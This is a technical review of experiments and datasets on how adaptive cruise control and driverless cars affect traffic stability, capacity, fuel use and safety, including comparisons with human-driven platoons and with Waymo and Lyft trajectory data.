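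The oscillation had little effect on the car's owner. When the team removed it from the recorded speeds and recalculated fuel use, consumption fell by only 1%. It could affect the cars behind more, because typical ACC systems amplify oscillations with a period of 27 seconds. In one recording, the oscillating car drove in the middle of a platoon, and the speed of the car behind it oscillated even more.

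Donà and colleagues simulated longer platoons to estimate the wider effect. When the lead car's speed oscillated, the typical acceleration and braking in a 20-car platoon more than doubled. Flow fell by just 1.5%, and in a five-car platoon it hardly changed. The simulated cars may also have reacted to small speed changes that real systems ignore, so the real effects could be even smaller. The fault seems more likely to cause discomfort and small waves than to reduce capacity directly.

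### Energy use and near-collisions

Every unnecessary slowdown wastes energy because the car has to speed up again. At ZalaZONE, the researchers calculated the energy each car needed at its wheels and compared the followers with the leader. On the flat area, followers on the shortest gap setting used about 20% more than the leader at 30 km/h, and 32% to 37% more at 40 km/h. The last car in the platoon used up to 71% more. On the longest setting, followers averaged between 4% less and 9% more than the leader.

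The calculation did not include the energy that electric and hybrid cars recover when they brake. Nine of the ten cars could recover some, so their actual losses would have been smaller. The calculation still shows that the car that starts a disturbance uses the least extra energy and the cars at the back use the most.

Short gaps also made the platoon less safe. A common safety measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two cars would touch if both kept their current speed. Researchers set the danger threshold somewhere between 1.5 and 4 seconds. On the hilly course, time to collision for the last cars in the short-gap platoons often fell below 4 seconds and sometimes below 1.5, even though the leader drove at a nearly constant speed.

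There were no crashes, but several times a driver or the automatic emergency brakes had to intervene. The researchers, who were in the cars, were not confident that even expert drivers could have avoided a crash if the leader had braked harder. On the flat area with the longest setting, safety improved towards the back of the platoon. A rear driver's risk therefore depends on the settings of all the cars ahead, which that driver cannot know.

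### Capacity on short and long settings

An unstable platoon can still carry many cars an hour while its speed is steady. To measure steady capacity, Li and colleagues used periods of at least ten seconds when each car's speed varied by no more than 1 mph and the distance between the cars varied by no more than a metre. For each car model, they fitted a straight line to distance against speed. The line's slope is the time gap, and its value at zero speed gives the jam spacing plus one car length. Both values go into the capacity formula, and together they define the car model's flow–density curve.

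The table groups some of the models by maker, with projected road capacities at 105 km/h calculated from the fitted lines.

| Cars | Time gap, shortest setting | Capacity, shortest setting | Time gap, longest setting | Capacity, longest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 2018 models from one maker | 0.8–0.9 s | 2,640–2,900 | 2.0–2.3 s | 1,380–1,460 |
| Three 2018 SUVs from another maker | 0.6–1.3 s | 2,500–2,980 | 2.0 s | 1,550–1,660 |
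| One 2015 electric saloon | 0.6 s | 3,590 | 1.8 s | 1,650 |

The comparable average for human drivers is about 2,050 vehicles an hour. All eight models exceed it on their shortest setting and fall below it on their longest. Li and colleagues also found that four models they tested separately kept the same spacing wherever they were in the platoon, and that switching two of them to a sportier engine mode made no difference.

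The first row includes the model from the seven-car platoon. On the setting that could in theory give up to 40% more capacity than human drivers, a disturbance grew by 23% at each following car. A busy lane always has disturbances, so traffic could not sustain that flow for long.

In the tests at ZalaZONE, the researchers compared the platoon's average flow as it slowed down with its average flow as it sped up again. Flow is usually lower during acceleration because cars leave larger gaps, an effect known as traffic hysteresis. When the leader slowed from 40 km/h to 20 and the platoon then sped up again, the difference was 407 vehicles an hour on the shortest setting, 106 on the medium setting and 4 on the longest.

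Before the slowdown, the short-gap platoon had a flow of around 2,000 vehicles an hour, clearly the highest of the three. Afterwards, its flow was about the same as the medium-gap platoon's. When the leader slowed by more, the medium setting had the highest flow. The longest setting always had the lowest flow, however well it damped the disturbance. On a road with frequent disturbances, the best setting for traffic may lie in the middle of the range.

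Mixing gap settings could work better still. On the hilly course, the team put one or two cars on their longest setting in the middle of a platoon that otherwise used the shortest. This cut the hysteresis considerably, and at the higher test speeds the mixed platoon had the highest flow as it sped up again. It also used 6% to 10% less energy. The result depends on that course, but it suggests that a few drivers who leave long gaps can help the traffic behind them even though they take up more road.

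According to the fitted lines, at short settings a change from free-flowing to congested traffic could travel backwards through a line of vehicles of one large SUV model at over 100 km/h, compared with 10 to 20 km/h among human drivers. The speed is so high because this SUV combines a very short time gap with a large jam spacing. Drivers further back would have much less time to react to a slowdown ahead. However, no one has observed such a wave, and an unstable platoon would not move neatly from one steady state to another.

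The straight lines also imply that most ACC cars stop much further apart than human drivers do. The average of 9.9 m per car given earlier comes from the one model that Li and colleagues measured at a standstill, an electric saloon, and its line had predicted 15 m. Projected jam spacings for the other models are therefore probably too large as well. (Two sentences in the paper describe ACC jam spacing as smaller than that of human drivers, but its data show the opposite.)

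Even the measured distance could hold up traffic in a town. A turning lane 100 m long holds 14 cars at the 7 m each that human drivers take up, but only 10 at 9.9 m. If 12 cars want to turn, the last two block the through lane. This may happen at every red light, although each car keeps a safe distance and drives smoothly.

### Electric and combustion cars

Electric motors respond faster than combustion engines, so electric cars should be able to follow more smoothly. The Joint Research Centre has published its recordings in the OpenACC database, which can be used to compare electric and combustion cars. It covers up to 27 car models in platoons of two to ten cars, with speeds and distances recorded ten times a second.

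Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, split the platoons into pairs of one leader and one follower. They had 269 pairs with a battery-electric follower but only 57 with a combustion follower. To make the two groups comparable, they used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two speed records in time to measure how similar they are, and kept the ten most typical pairs of each type.

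The electric cars drove more smoothly: their speed typically differed from the target by 0.39 m/s, compared with 0.66 m/s for the combustion cars. Even the most variable electric car was steadier than the median combustion car. The difference is noticeable but tentative, because there were only ten pairs for each type of car.

The study's estimates of the gap at which followers reach full speed are weaker. They put it at 6.2 m for electric cars and 15 m for combustion cars, which would mean that electric cars use road space far more efficiently. But at any speed above 28 km/h, 6.2 m is less than the ISO standard's 0.8-second minimum. A gap that short is not credible as a general description of ACC on a motorway, and the fitted curve probably reflects the mixture of speeds in a small sample.

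The main safety result is that electric cars spent 86% less time with a time to collision below one second. Such moments were rare in both groups, at 0.003% of the time for electric cars and 0.023% for combustion cars. The data cover about 40 hours, so if every pair contributed equally, these percentages amount to roughly four seconds of driving for electric cars and six for combustion cars. At a threshold of three seconds, the electric cars did slightly worse.

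Three of the five battery-electric cars at ZalaZONE were Teslas, so comparing the cars by motor type partly compares Tesla's software with other manufacturers'. Ciuffo and colleagues had expected electric cars to be more stable but found no difference in their own tests. A motor that responds faster gives engineers more room to design a stable controller, but they can still design an unstable one.

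### What a single lane leaves out

A line of only ACC cars on a closed track is a severe test, and such a line would be rare in motorway traffic. If 30% of drivers on a motorway have ACC switched on and are randomly mixed with the rest, the chance that seven successive cars are all using it is about one in 4,600, and the chance that they are also the same model on the same setting is much smaller. Human drivers between ACC cars may damp the disturbance or amplify it further, but experiments with only ACC cars don't test this.

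Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars with ACC and lane centring for almost 500 km on public roads. Other drivers kept cutting in, which made it hard to keep the platoon together, and groups of more than three or four cars became too unstable to continue safely. Each cut-in suddenly shortens a gap and creates a new disturbance. A controller that does well behind a steady leader on a track may handle this badly.

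The tests also had no slip roads or lane drops, so they did not measure the capacity of a real bottleneck. Drivers were told to leave ACC on unless safety required otherwise, but owners can switch it off or choose a longer gap if the car lurches. Motorway capacity depends on how often they do so, and could be the 2,900 vehicles an hour of a short setting, the 1,400 of a long one, or some other figure.

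The test cars are also getting old. Every car in the seven-car, AstaZero and ZalaZONE platoons was from model year 2019 or earlier, while about two-thirds of new American cars had ACC by 2023. The three cars tested on German motorways were newer, and one of them could not hold a steady speed. But three cars are too few to judge newer models by, and that test did not include a long platoon of the kind that revealed the faults in the 2018 models.

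## Automated cars compared with human drivers

Most of the track tests had no human drivers to compare the ACC cars with, so they can't show whether traffic got worse when software replaced a driver. Few experiments come close to the best comparison, in which the same people would drive the same cars behind the same leader, once with the system off and once with it on.

Ordinary traffic makes the comparison harder, because drivers choose when to use ACC. Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions*, note that several road studies found longer gaps with ACC on, but that drivers may have been using it mainly in light traffic. The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) covers platoons in China and the United States whose drivers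 were told either to "catch up" or to "drive normally". Speed variation grew along the platoon in both cases, but the growth in acceleration followed a different pattern, which the researchers linked to how closely people followed. The same ACC car could look smoother when compared with hurrying drivers than with unhurried ones.

### A human platoon and a simulated ACC platoon

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* that human drivers damp disturbances while production ACC amplifies them. (This is a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who tested Openpilot.) Their evidence on human drivers comes from 25 cars driven in single file near Hefei, China. In the one run the paper shows, the leader averaged 39 km/h, small changes in speed stayed scattered along the platoon, and no stop-and-go wave formed.

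No comparable recording of a long ACC platoon exists, so the team simulated one. They kept the leader's recorded speeds and replaced the 24 followers with identical ACC cars that used the standard control law with a delay. They took the parameters from those Gunter and colleagues had fitted to production cars from 2018 or earlier. Six bands of slow traffic formed and grew as they travelled backwards.

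The team then did the same for four recorded runs, from smooth to badly disturbed. In the table, speed variation is the standard deviation of the followers' speeds, and "nearly stopped" means below 5 km/h.

| Run | Average speed, human drivers | Speed variation, human / ACC | Time nearly stopped, human / ACC | Extra fuel with ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 28 km/h | 5.9 / 31.4 km/h | 0.3% / 35.5% | 370% |
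| Mild disturbance | 29 km/h | 11.6 / 35.1 km/h | 8.6% / 40.5% | 396% |
| Strong disturbance | 45 km/h | 26.8 / 47.3 km/h | 15.2% / 36.0% | 331% |
| Repeated stop-and-go | 13 km/h | 7.2 / 18.5 km/h | 10.2% / 43.8% | 169% |

Average speeds were almost the same for both platoons, so the extra fuel comes from repeated braking and acceleration.

### Human platoons amplify disturbances too

Earlier reports on the same experiment contradict the claim about human drivers. *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2014) describes how the 25 drivers followed one another along 3.2 km of suburban road in January 2013, behind a leader who tried to hold a set speed. Speed variation increased from the front of the platoon to the back. Even when the leader was not especially slow, speeds near the back varied by more than 20 km/h. When the leader drove at 15 km/h,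 some of the rear cars occasionally stopped, and at 7 km/h they stopped repeatedly. *On some experimental features of car-following behavior and how to model them* (2015), which the 2026 paper cites for these data, also reports stop-and-go driving at the back of slow platoons.

*Experimental features of emissions and fuel consumption in a car-following platoon* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that the speed oscillation grew as it travelled along the human platoon, and that calculated fuel use also rose towards the back. Shirui Zhou, Junfang Tian and Rui Jiang worked on both this paper and the 2026 one. The 2026 table is consistent with this finding, as the human drivers were nearly stopped for 15% of the time in the run with a strong disturbance.

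The displayed run may still have been smooth, but one smooth run out of 35 doesn't show that human platoons are stable. Speed variation can grow from car to car without forming a wave, and there was little time for one to form. At 39 km/h the leader covers 3.2 km in about five minutes, whereas the drivers on Sugiyama's ring took about ten minutes to produce a jam.

### The simulated ACC cars are not realistic

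The track tests support the direction of the ACC part of the claim, since nearly all production cars amplified speed changes on short gap settings. The size of the effect is less certain. In the "stable" run, the simulated cars averaged 28 km/h with a standard deviation of 31. Because speeds can't be negative, a spread that large means some cars at times exceeded 60 km/h, more than twice the average.

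Their braking was even less realistic. The simulation limited commanded acceleration and braking to 3 m/s², yet the typical acceleration (root mean square) was 6.2 m/s² in the stable run and 8.5 m/s² in the strongly disturbed one. If the cars never sped up at more than 3 m/s², a value of 6.2 requires some braking at 12 m/s² or more, harder than an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. Zhou and colleagues explain that the figures include hard braking in stop-and-go events. Real ACC cars would have handed over to the driver or the emergency brakes long before braking that hard.

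The speeds are also a poor match for the cars, because three of the four runs averaged less than 30 km/h and ACC in four of Gunter and colleagues' seven 2018 car models worked only above 40 km/h. The simulated cars were identical, which tends to exaggerate amplification, whereas the human platoon had 24 different followers.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their fuel figures come from a single calibrated ACC system and are not predictions for ACC in general. The group's 2023 paper gives another reason for caution, because three standard models of human driving predicted fuel use well for pairs of cars but not for a platoon of 25. In the simulated platoon, fuel use was nearly constant from front to back, unlike in the real one.

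### Varying gaps as a source of stability

Human platoons may be less stable than the 2026 paper suggests, but its explanation for their stability is still worth considering. Zhou and colleagues plotted following distance against speed and marked the range containing the middle 90% of distances. For production ACC, both edges of this range rose in nearly straight lines, as a constant time gap implies. For human drivers, the upper edge, which marks the most cautious following distances, rose much more steeply above a certain speed.

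In a second experiment, used to find out why, 11 drivers each followed a lead car through the same speed changes several times, for 109 runs in all. The bend appeared for every driver, at speeds between about 14 and 34 km/h. It also appeared in recordings from Californian motorways.

At any given speed, the drivers' time gaps fitted a distribution with two parts:

*T* = *G* + *E*

*G* is the driver's usual gap, which varies evenly around an average. *E* is an extra margin that is usually small but occasionally long, with an average of *τ* seconds. The gap that drivers exceed only 5% of the time is roughly the usual gap plus three times *τ*, so the upper edge depends heavily on *τ*. In the fitted formula,

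1/*τ* = *A* × *v* × e^(−*Bv*)

where *v* is speed and *A* and *B* are constants. This makes *τ* shortest at a speed of 1/*B*, or 23.7 km/h. As drivers go faster than that, they leave a long margin more often.

A long margin could calm traffic because the driver can let it shrink when the car ahead slows and doesn't have to restore it straight away. This resembles Kerner's idea that drivers in dense traffic accept a range of gaps. An ACC car with a fixed time gap corrects every deviation from that gap, which can make it slow down more than the car ahead does.

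However, the formula makes the effect small at the speeds where the paper shows its fit. At 34 km/h, the top of that range, *τ* is only 8% longer than its minimum. At 47 km/h it would be 35% longer, and at 100 km/h almost six times as long, which is not believable. The result applies to slow traffic and provides little evidence about motorways at normal speed. The team did not simulate drivers with and without the bend to see whether it damps anything. Their description of the mechanism as plausible is fair.

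Jiang and colleagues had already tested a simpler version. One of their drivers held a nearly constant 25 km/h while the spacing drifted from about 15 m to more than 30 m. In four standard models with one preferred spacing at each speed, disturbances grew faster and faster towards the back of the platoon. When the researchers let one model's time gap vary randomly between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds, disturbances still grew, but at a slowing rate towards the back, and the simulation closely matched the real platoon. In a simulated line of 600 cars, traffic was quite stable at 65 km/h, but jams appeared more and more often at lower speeds.

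Human variation also starts disturbances. *On the role of speed adaptation and spacing indifference in traffic instability* (2016) treats each driver as copying the speed of the car ahead with a small random error. The errors add up along the platoon, so the standard deviation of speed grows with the square root of the number of followers. The sixteenth follower's speed therefore varies four times as much as the first's. Software that copied human inconsistency would reproduce these errors. Designers would do better to let a car tolerate small gap errors when its speed already matches that of the car ahead.

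### Mixed platoons on a test track

A Chinese experiment comes much closer to a fair comparison. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes tests held in October 2021 on a straight track about 1.5 km long. The team put six programmable automated cars into platoons of 7, 10, 13 and 20 vehicles, with the leader on cruise control at 20 or 30 km/h. For the three longer platoons, they repeated the test with people driving all the cars, in the same order. They told the drivers to follow closely, as they would on an expressway in rush hour.

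The automated cars used the standard control law with both gains set to 0.3 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The table compares each mixed platoon with its all-human version. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the platoon's average speed. This deviation is low when the whole platoon moves steadily.

| Vehicles | Automated share of followers | Extra length of mixed platoon, 20 / 30 km/h | Speed variation at 20 km/h, human / mixed | Speed variation at 30 km/h, human / mixed |
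|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 30% / 27% | 1.6 / 0.4 km/h | 1.8 / 0.6 km/h |
| 13 | 50% | 25% / 30% | 1.1 / 1.0 km/h | 1.5 / 1.1 km/h |
| 20 | 32% | 15% / 20% | 1.1 / 1.1 km/h | 2.3 / 1.1 km/h |

With six automated cars among nine followers, the platoon was much steadier than with human drivers. With 12 or 19 followers, Zheng and colleagues found no significant effect on how speed variation grew from car to car. (The 20-car platoon's average speed did vary less at 30 km/h, but the team had only two human runs at that speed.)

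The automated cars made traffic steadier but used more road space. A platoon that is 30% longer at the same speed carries about 23% fewer cars an hour. When there were too few automated cars to steady the traffic, the platoon was still 15% to 30% longer, so at these settings a low share of automated cars reduces capacity without improving stability.

These cars were steadier than human drivers even though their controller is string unstable in theory. Their settings give a value of 1.6 in the stability condition, which requires at least 2. They were probably steadier because the leader held a constant speed, which gave them very little to amplify, while the human drivers produced their own disturbances. The experiment therefore shows that the automated cars created less variation than people did, but the ranking could have been different if the leader had braked occasionally.

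In the team's simulations of the 20-car platoon, better settings removed most of the conflict between stability and capacity. Raising the speed-difference gain from 0.3 to 1.0 made the platoon steadier and shortened it slightly, from 252 m to 247 m. Lengthening the time gap from 1.4 to 2.6 seconds also made it steadier, but stretched it from 251 m to 282 m. With the gain lowered to 0.2, one car ran into another as the platoon got up to speed.

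### The Ford and Vanderbilt test

ACC did best against human drivers in a demonstration by the carmaker Ford. It took place at Ford's Michigan proving ground in late June 2018, according to *Vanderbilt, Ford team up to measure impacts of Adaptive Cruise Control*, a note from Daniel Work's research group at Vanderbilt University (Work Lab). Ford (2018) describes three lanes of 12 cars on a high-speed oval, with the leaders slowing from 97 km/h to 64 km/h. Without ACC, each driver braked harder than the one ahead, so the slowdown deepened towards the back. With ACC, the cars did better in almost every braking test. In one run, the last car slowed by only 8 km/h instead of coming to a standstill. The results were similar when only one car in three had ACC on.

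This is close to the ideal design, because the same 36 people drove the same course with and without the system. But Ford was promoting a product, and its announcement omits the gap settings and gives a measured result for only one run, presumably a good one.

Two details of the set-up probably helped ACC. First, the slowdown must have been short, because the last car slowed by only 8 km/h when the leader slowed by 33. In a longer slowdown, every car would have had to come down to the leader's speed. Even a string-unstable controller can damp brief braking. Second, Ford set the ACC cars to a maximum of 100 km/h, just above the leaders' cruising speed, so they could hardly overshoot when traffic sped up again and had less need to brake afterwards.

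Work told Good Morning America that ACC systems "can actually outperform the human drivers in dissipating these waves". Within a year, his team had published tests of seven models from two other makers, all of which were string unstable. Vanderbilt University's account of those tests gives one possible reason people might do better. Human drivers can watch several vehicles ahead, which researchers call multianticipation, while these systems' sensors detect only the car immediately in front. A driver who sees brake lights three cars ahead can ease off before the car in front slows.

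### Why the comparisons disagree

The lead cars behaved differently in these experiments. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the leader held a steady speed to test how much disturbance the followers create, and human drivers did badly. Ford's lead cars braked hard, and inattentive or slow drivers overreacted. Gunter and colleagues' tests included gentler speed changes, which an attentive driver might smooth out but a production ACC system amplifies.

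ACC cars could keep a steadier speed than human drivers in a short platoon but a less steady one in a long platoon. In an invented example, each human driver adds a random speed variation of 1 km/h, and the total grows with the square root of the number of cars. ACC cars add no variation of their own, but each enlarges the disturbance it receives by 10%, starting from 1 km/h. After seven cars, the variation is 2.6 km/h with human drivers and 1.9 km/h with ACC. After 24 cars, it is 4.9 km/h with human drivers and 9.8 km/h with ACC. The example leaves out that people also amplify hard braking.

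How steadily ACC drives also depends on the gap setting and the make of car. On the evidence so far, it is generally neither steadier nor less steady than a human driver, so any comparison needs to specify the model, the gap setting and the kind of disturbance.

### Seven cars in Dutch traffic

On public roads, other drivers interfere with the platoon. *Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Knoop, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the seven-car trip mentioned earlier, a 465 km drive through the Netherlands in June 2018 with cars from Tesla, BMW, Mercedes and Audi. The platoon's drivers chose the shortest gap setting. They had permission to stay in the left lane and typically drove 10 km/h above the limit to avoid holding up the traffic behind.

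Other drivers still cut in front of the test cars. The shortest adaptive cruise control (ACC) settings left a larger gap than Dutch motorists often do. A busy lane on Dutch roads carries 2,150 vehicles an hour, or one every 1.67 seconds. When the test drivers expected a car to cut in, they moved towards that car's side of their own lane to make the gap look smaller.

Slowdowns grew along the platoon. When the leader slowed from about 105 km/h to 95, two of the followers dropped to around 75. When the leader slowed from 100 to 70, the last car fell to about 40. In a tunnel where traffic was otherwise flowing freely, a vehicle ahead of the platoon slowed to 80 km/h and the last car fell below 40, which surprised the driver behind it.

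The greatest danger came when the leader slowed, sped up and slowed again. The drivers had set their ACC to a speed above the leader's so that the platoon would stay together. Cars at the back were therefore still accelerating to catch up when cars at the front were already braking. Drivers sometimes had to step in to avoid a collision. Ford's low maximum speed would have prevented much of this.

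Knoop and colleagues did not record a platoon of human drivers on the same trip, and seven people following one another closely might also have amplified the slowdowns. The trip is therefore good evidence that a line of such cars can endanger the traffic behind it, but weaker evidence that ordinary drivers would have done better.

### Following distance and getting away from a stop

In most direct comparisons, cars follow at longer distances with ACC than with human driving. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Schakel and colleagues observed eight people driving four ACC models. In saturated traffic, the cars kept longer distances and headways with ACC, which suggests a loss of capacity. Because the traffic was heavy, this result is less likely to be explained by people using ACC only on quiet roads, but the sample was small. In an earlier study of 20 Volkswagen Passats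 over six months, headways were longer on average with ACC but varied less.

In older road tests that Varotto and colleagues review, drivers' average headway fell from 1.79 seconds to 1.40 in the ten seconds after they switched ACC off. A lane carries about 2,010 vehicles an hour at the first headway and about 2,570 at the second. But people often switch ACC off as they close in on a slower car or prepare to change lane, so the shorter headway may be temporary.

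The gap settings a manufacturer chooses can affect road capacity. For *Car-following Characteristics of Adaptive Cruise Control from Empirical Data*, Goodall and Lan (2020) drove a 2017 Audi Q7 with ACC in live traffic on motorways and on main roads with traffic lights. The car offered gaps of 1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.6 seconds, and returned to 1.8 whenever the driver restarted it, so a driver who prefers a shorter gap has to select it again on every trip. On the longest setting, a lane of such cars at 100 km/h would carry only about 940 vehicles an hour.

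At traffic lights, the Audi compared well with human drivers. On average, it began moving 1.59 seconds after the car ahead, slightly quicker than the two seconds traffic engineers usually assume. It also accelerated briskly, at 2 m/s² or more between 10 and 50 km/h, unlike the train-like cars in the junction simulations. It stopped about 3.5 m behind the car in front, so a 5 m car would take up 8.5 m of the queue. This is more than the 7 m typical of human drivers but less than the 9.9 m of the electric saloon in the track tests.

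These start-up times come from only six stops. Goodall and Lan measured the standstill distance at eight stops, but at two of them ACC switched off after the car had stopped, so the driver had to pull away manually. An inattentive driver could then delay everyone behind.

### Energy use in live traffic

Knoop and colleagues estimated how much their platoon's instability increased fuel use over 54 minutes of motorway driving. They put the speeds of the first and last cars through the same fuel model, to remove the effect of differences between the cars. The estimates were 15.2 litres for the first car and 41.2 litres for the last, over roughly 100 km.

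They consider both figures too high in absolute terms, because the model dates from the 1980s, but think the comparison is valid. The difference between the two cars is probably exaggerated too, because the printed formula gives hard acceleration about 14 times the weight it has in the version of the model that Zhou and colleagues used in 2023. Unless this is only a misprint, the true difference would be far smaller.

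A more credible estimate comes from He and colleagues (2020), who drove five cars on a motorway in real traffic, with human drivers in the first and last and ACC in the three between. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of the results, the ACC followers used 2.7% to 20.5% more energy than the followers in the all-human comparison, and energy use tended to increase along the line. These increases are much smaller than the 169% to 396% in the simulated 25-car platoon. Zheng and colleagues also cite three-car tests by Shi and colleagues in which automated cars always used less fuel than human drivers. Those tests had only two automated followers, so disturbances had little chance to grow.

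### When drivers switch ACC off or override it

A car with ACC is under human control for part of each trip, and the changeovers can also disturb traffic. In a study by Varotto and colleagues on the A99 motorway around Munich in the summer of 2015, 23 BMW employees each drove a BMW 5 Series about 35 km during peak hours, using ACC when they thought it appropriate. They switched it off 119 times, usually by braking, and overrode it with the accelerator 207 times, which is on average one intervention every 2.5 km.

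In dense traffic, speed fell from 44.4 km/h to 33.9 km/h in the four seconds after a driver switched ACC off. After an override, it rose from 37.3 km/h to 44.7 km/h in five seconds. (The paper gives this increase as 6.5 km/h, but the two speeds differ by 7.4 km/h.) A drop of 10 km/h is as large as the disturbances that grew along the test-track platoons, so a changeover could start a traffic wave by itself.

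Some of this braking would have happened anyway, because drivers often took over when they were closing in on a slower car. But at similar distances and speed differences, one driver braked at 1.15 m/s² on average just after switching ACC off, compared with 0.18 m/s² in ordinary manual driving. For another driver, the averages were 0.72 and 0.20 m/s². This suggests that drivers brake harder when they have just taken over, although the comparison covers only two people and a few seconds of driving each.

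ACC disengaged on its own 52 times, 42 of them because the car had stood still for more than three seconds. The car then moved off only when the driver pressed the accelerator.

Drivers who override adaptive cruise control (ACC) by pressing the accelerator usually want to go faster than it would, so overrides could also recover some lost capacity. A car whose driver often intervenes therefore takes up less road space than its gap setting suggests. Stability tests that keep ACC on throughout also leave out the braking that occurs when control passes between the driver and ACC. Most traffic simulations of ACC omit both effects.

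## Driving data recorded around driverless cars

An ACC car returns control to its driver when traffic becomes too difficult, but a driverless car has to handle such traffic itself. It therefore tracks the road users around it with cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Some companies have published samples of the data these sensors record. Researchers use the samples to study how a driverless car follows other vehicles and how people drive near it.

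### Short clips from a few fleets

Waymo released its Open Dataset in August 2019. By August 2023 it had two parts, according to *A Review on Trajectory Datasets on Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2024). One had 2,030 clips with full sensor data, and the other had 103,354 clips with the paths of nearby road users and a 3D map. The clips come from six American cities or their surroundings, including San Francisco and Phoenix, and record positions ten times a second. Most studies use segments of 9 to 20 seconds.

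The data have no labels showing which car is following which, so for *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) picked out the pairs by hand from the first 1,000 clips, leaving out heavy vehicles, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. They found 196 pairs in which a Waymo car followed a human driver, 274 in which a human driver followed a Waymo car, and 1,032 with two human drivers. No clip contained two Waymo cars. Only 3.5% of the clips came from motorways and 0.7% from rainy days.

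The ride-hailing company Lyft published a much larger collection. *FollowNet* (2023) counts more than 170,000 scenes in it, each about 25 seconds long, in which an automated car follows a human driver or a human driver follows an automated car. But *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) notes that 20 cars recorded all of them on one fixed route over four months, so the same junctions appear repeatedly.

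The label "human-driven" is also imprecise in these datasets. *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (Zhao and Yu, 2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether a passing car has automation or is using it. Some of the motorway cars labelled human-driven probably had adaptive cruise control on.

### Fitting a model to a few seconds of driving

To compare drivers, researchers fit the same following model to each recorded pair. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model:

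acceleration = *a* × [1 − (speed ÷ desired speed)⁴ − (desired gap ÷ actual gap)²]

desired gap = jam spacing + *T* × speed + (speed × closing speed) ÷ (2√(*ab*))

Here *a* is the maximum acceleration, *b* a comfortable rate of braking and *T* the time-gap setting. For example, a car travelling at 36 km/h might have a desired speed of 54 km/h, a jam spacing of 2 m, *T* = 1.5 s and *a* = 1 m/s². Its desired gap is then 17 m. If it is 12 m behind a car going at the same speed, it brakes at 1.2 m/s².

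The fitting works as it did for the track-test cars, except that Hu and colleagues matched the recorded distance instead of the speed. But 20 seconds of steady driving contain almost no information about how hard a driver brakes.

Hu and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating 800 followers with known settings behind real leaders from the Waymo clips, then checking whether the fitting procedure could recover those settings. It recovered the time gap reasonably well in every case, and the jam spacing more accurately when the clip included a stop. Its estimates of other settings were sometimes badly wrong, so the team discarded those estimates for the kinds of clip where the procedure had failed. The test was somewhat easier than fitting real data, because the simulated followers obeyed the model exactly and real cars don't.

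### How Waymo's cars follow

Waymo's cars kept longer headways than human drivers. In the distributions that Hu and colleagues fitted, the median headway was about 3.5 seconds for the Waymo cars and 2.7 seconds for people. Headways this long are normal at low speed in a city. The Waymo headways were longer in all four speed ranges, up to 74 km/h, though the difference shrank as speed rose.

In a standing queue, each Waymo car took up 10.0 m, including its own length, compared with 7.9 m for a human-driven car behind another human-driven car. A human-driven car behind a Waymo took up only 6.7 m, possibly because the driver was curious about the car in front. This recovered roughly half of the lost space, so the two cars together occupied about 1 m more than two human-driven cars.

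The Waymo cars also responded more slowly than human drivers. Hu and colleagues measured the time between a change in the leader's driving, such as from steady following to braking, and the same change in the follower. It averaged 2.4 seconds for Waymo cars and 1.8 for human drivers behind other human drivers. The Waymo cars were slower for every kind of change, including pulling away after a stop, where the delay wastes green time at traffic lights. The researchers infer that the software is designed to wait before responding. A car with a long gap has time to do so, and no Waymo car in these clips came within two seconds of a collision at its current speed.

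A smaller share of the Waymo cars than of the human drivers was string unstable, mostly because the Waymo cars kept longer time gaps. This result is weaker evidence than the measured headways because it was calculated with a version of the model that responds instantly, although the same paper reports response times of over two seconds. If any of that time is true delay, the cars are less stable than calculated.

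### Long gaps in slow traffic, short gaps in fast traffic

*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) uses far more data, combining the Waymo clips with data from Lyft and Argoverse 2, highway recordings and the ACC tests in OpenACC. Its "automated vehicles" therefore include ordinary cars on cruise control as well as driverless ones.

The researchers cut the recordings into 10.65 million segments of four seconds each and sorted them by who was following whom. The segments overlap, so they represent far fewer separate encounters. A neural network estimated the model's settings from the first two seconds of a segment, and they compared the simulated follower with the real one over the next two. The average error was 0.33 m/s in speed and 0.41 m in the gap.

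| Follower and leader | Segments | Average fitted time gap | Average fitted jam spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated behind human | 2.42 million | 1.99 s | 2.4 m |
| Automated behind automated | 2.01 million | 1.43 s | 4.9 m |
| Human behind human | 3.52 million | 1.35 s | 2.4 m |
| Human behind automated | 2.70 million | 1.01 s | 0.4 m |

These averages cover all speeds. The settings are not literal descriptions of drivers, since nobody routinely stops 40 cm behind the car in front. Lyu and colleagues caution that the fitted values reflect the type of road as well as the driver.

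A second network learned which settings go with which speed and pairing, so it could supply varied drivers for simulations. In four 40-second test cases, the gaps kept by simulated followers with these settings differed from the real gaps by about 1.7 to 2.5 m.

Automated followers kept longer headways than human ones at 36 km/h but shorter ones at 72 and 108 km/h. A fully automated lane therefore carried fewer cars than a human one at the low speed and more at the two higher speeds. In mixed traffic at 36 km/h, the flow fell further because automated cars left especially long gaps behind human drivers. Grouping the automated cars together recovered some of this loss because fewer of them then followed a human driver.

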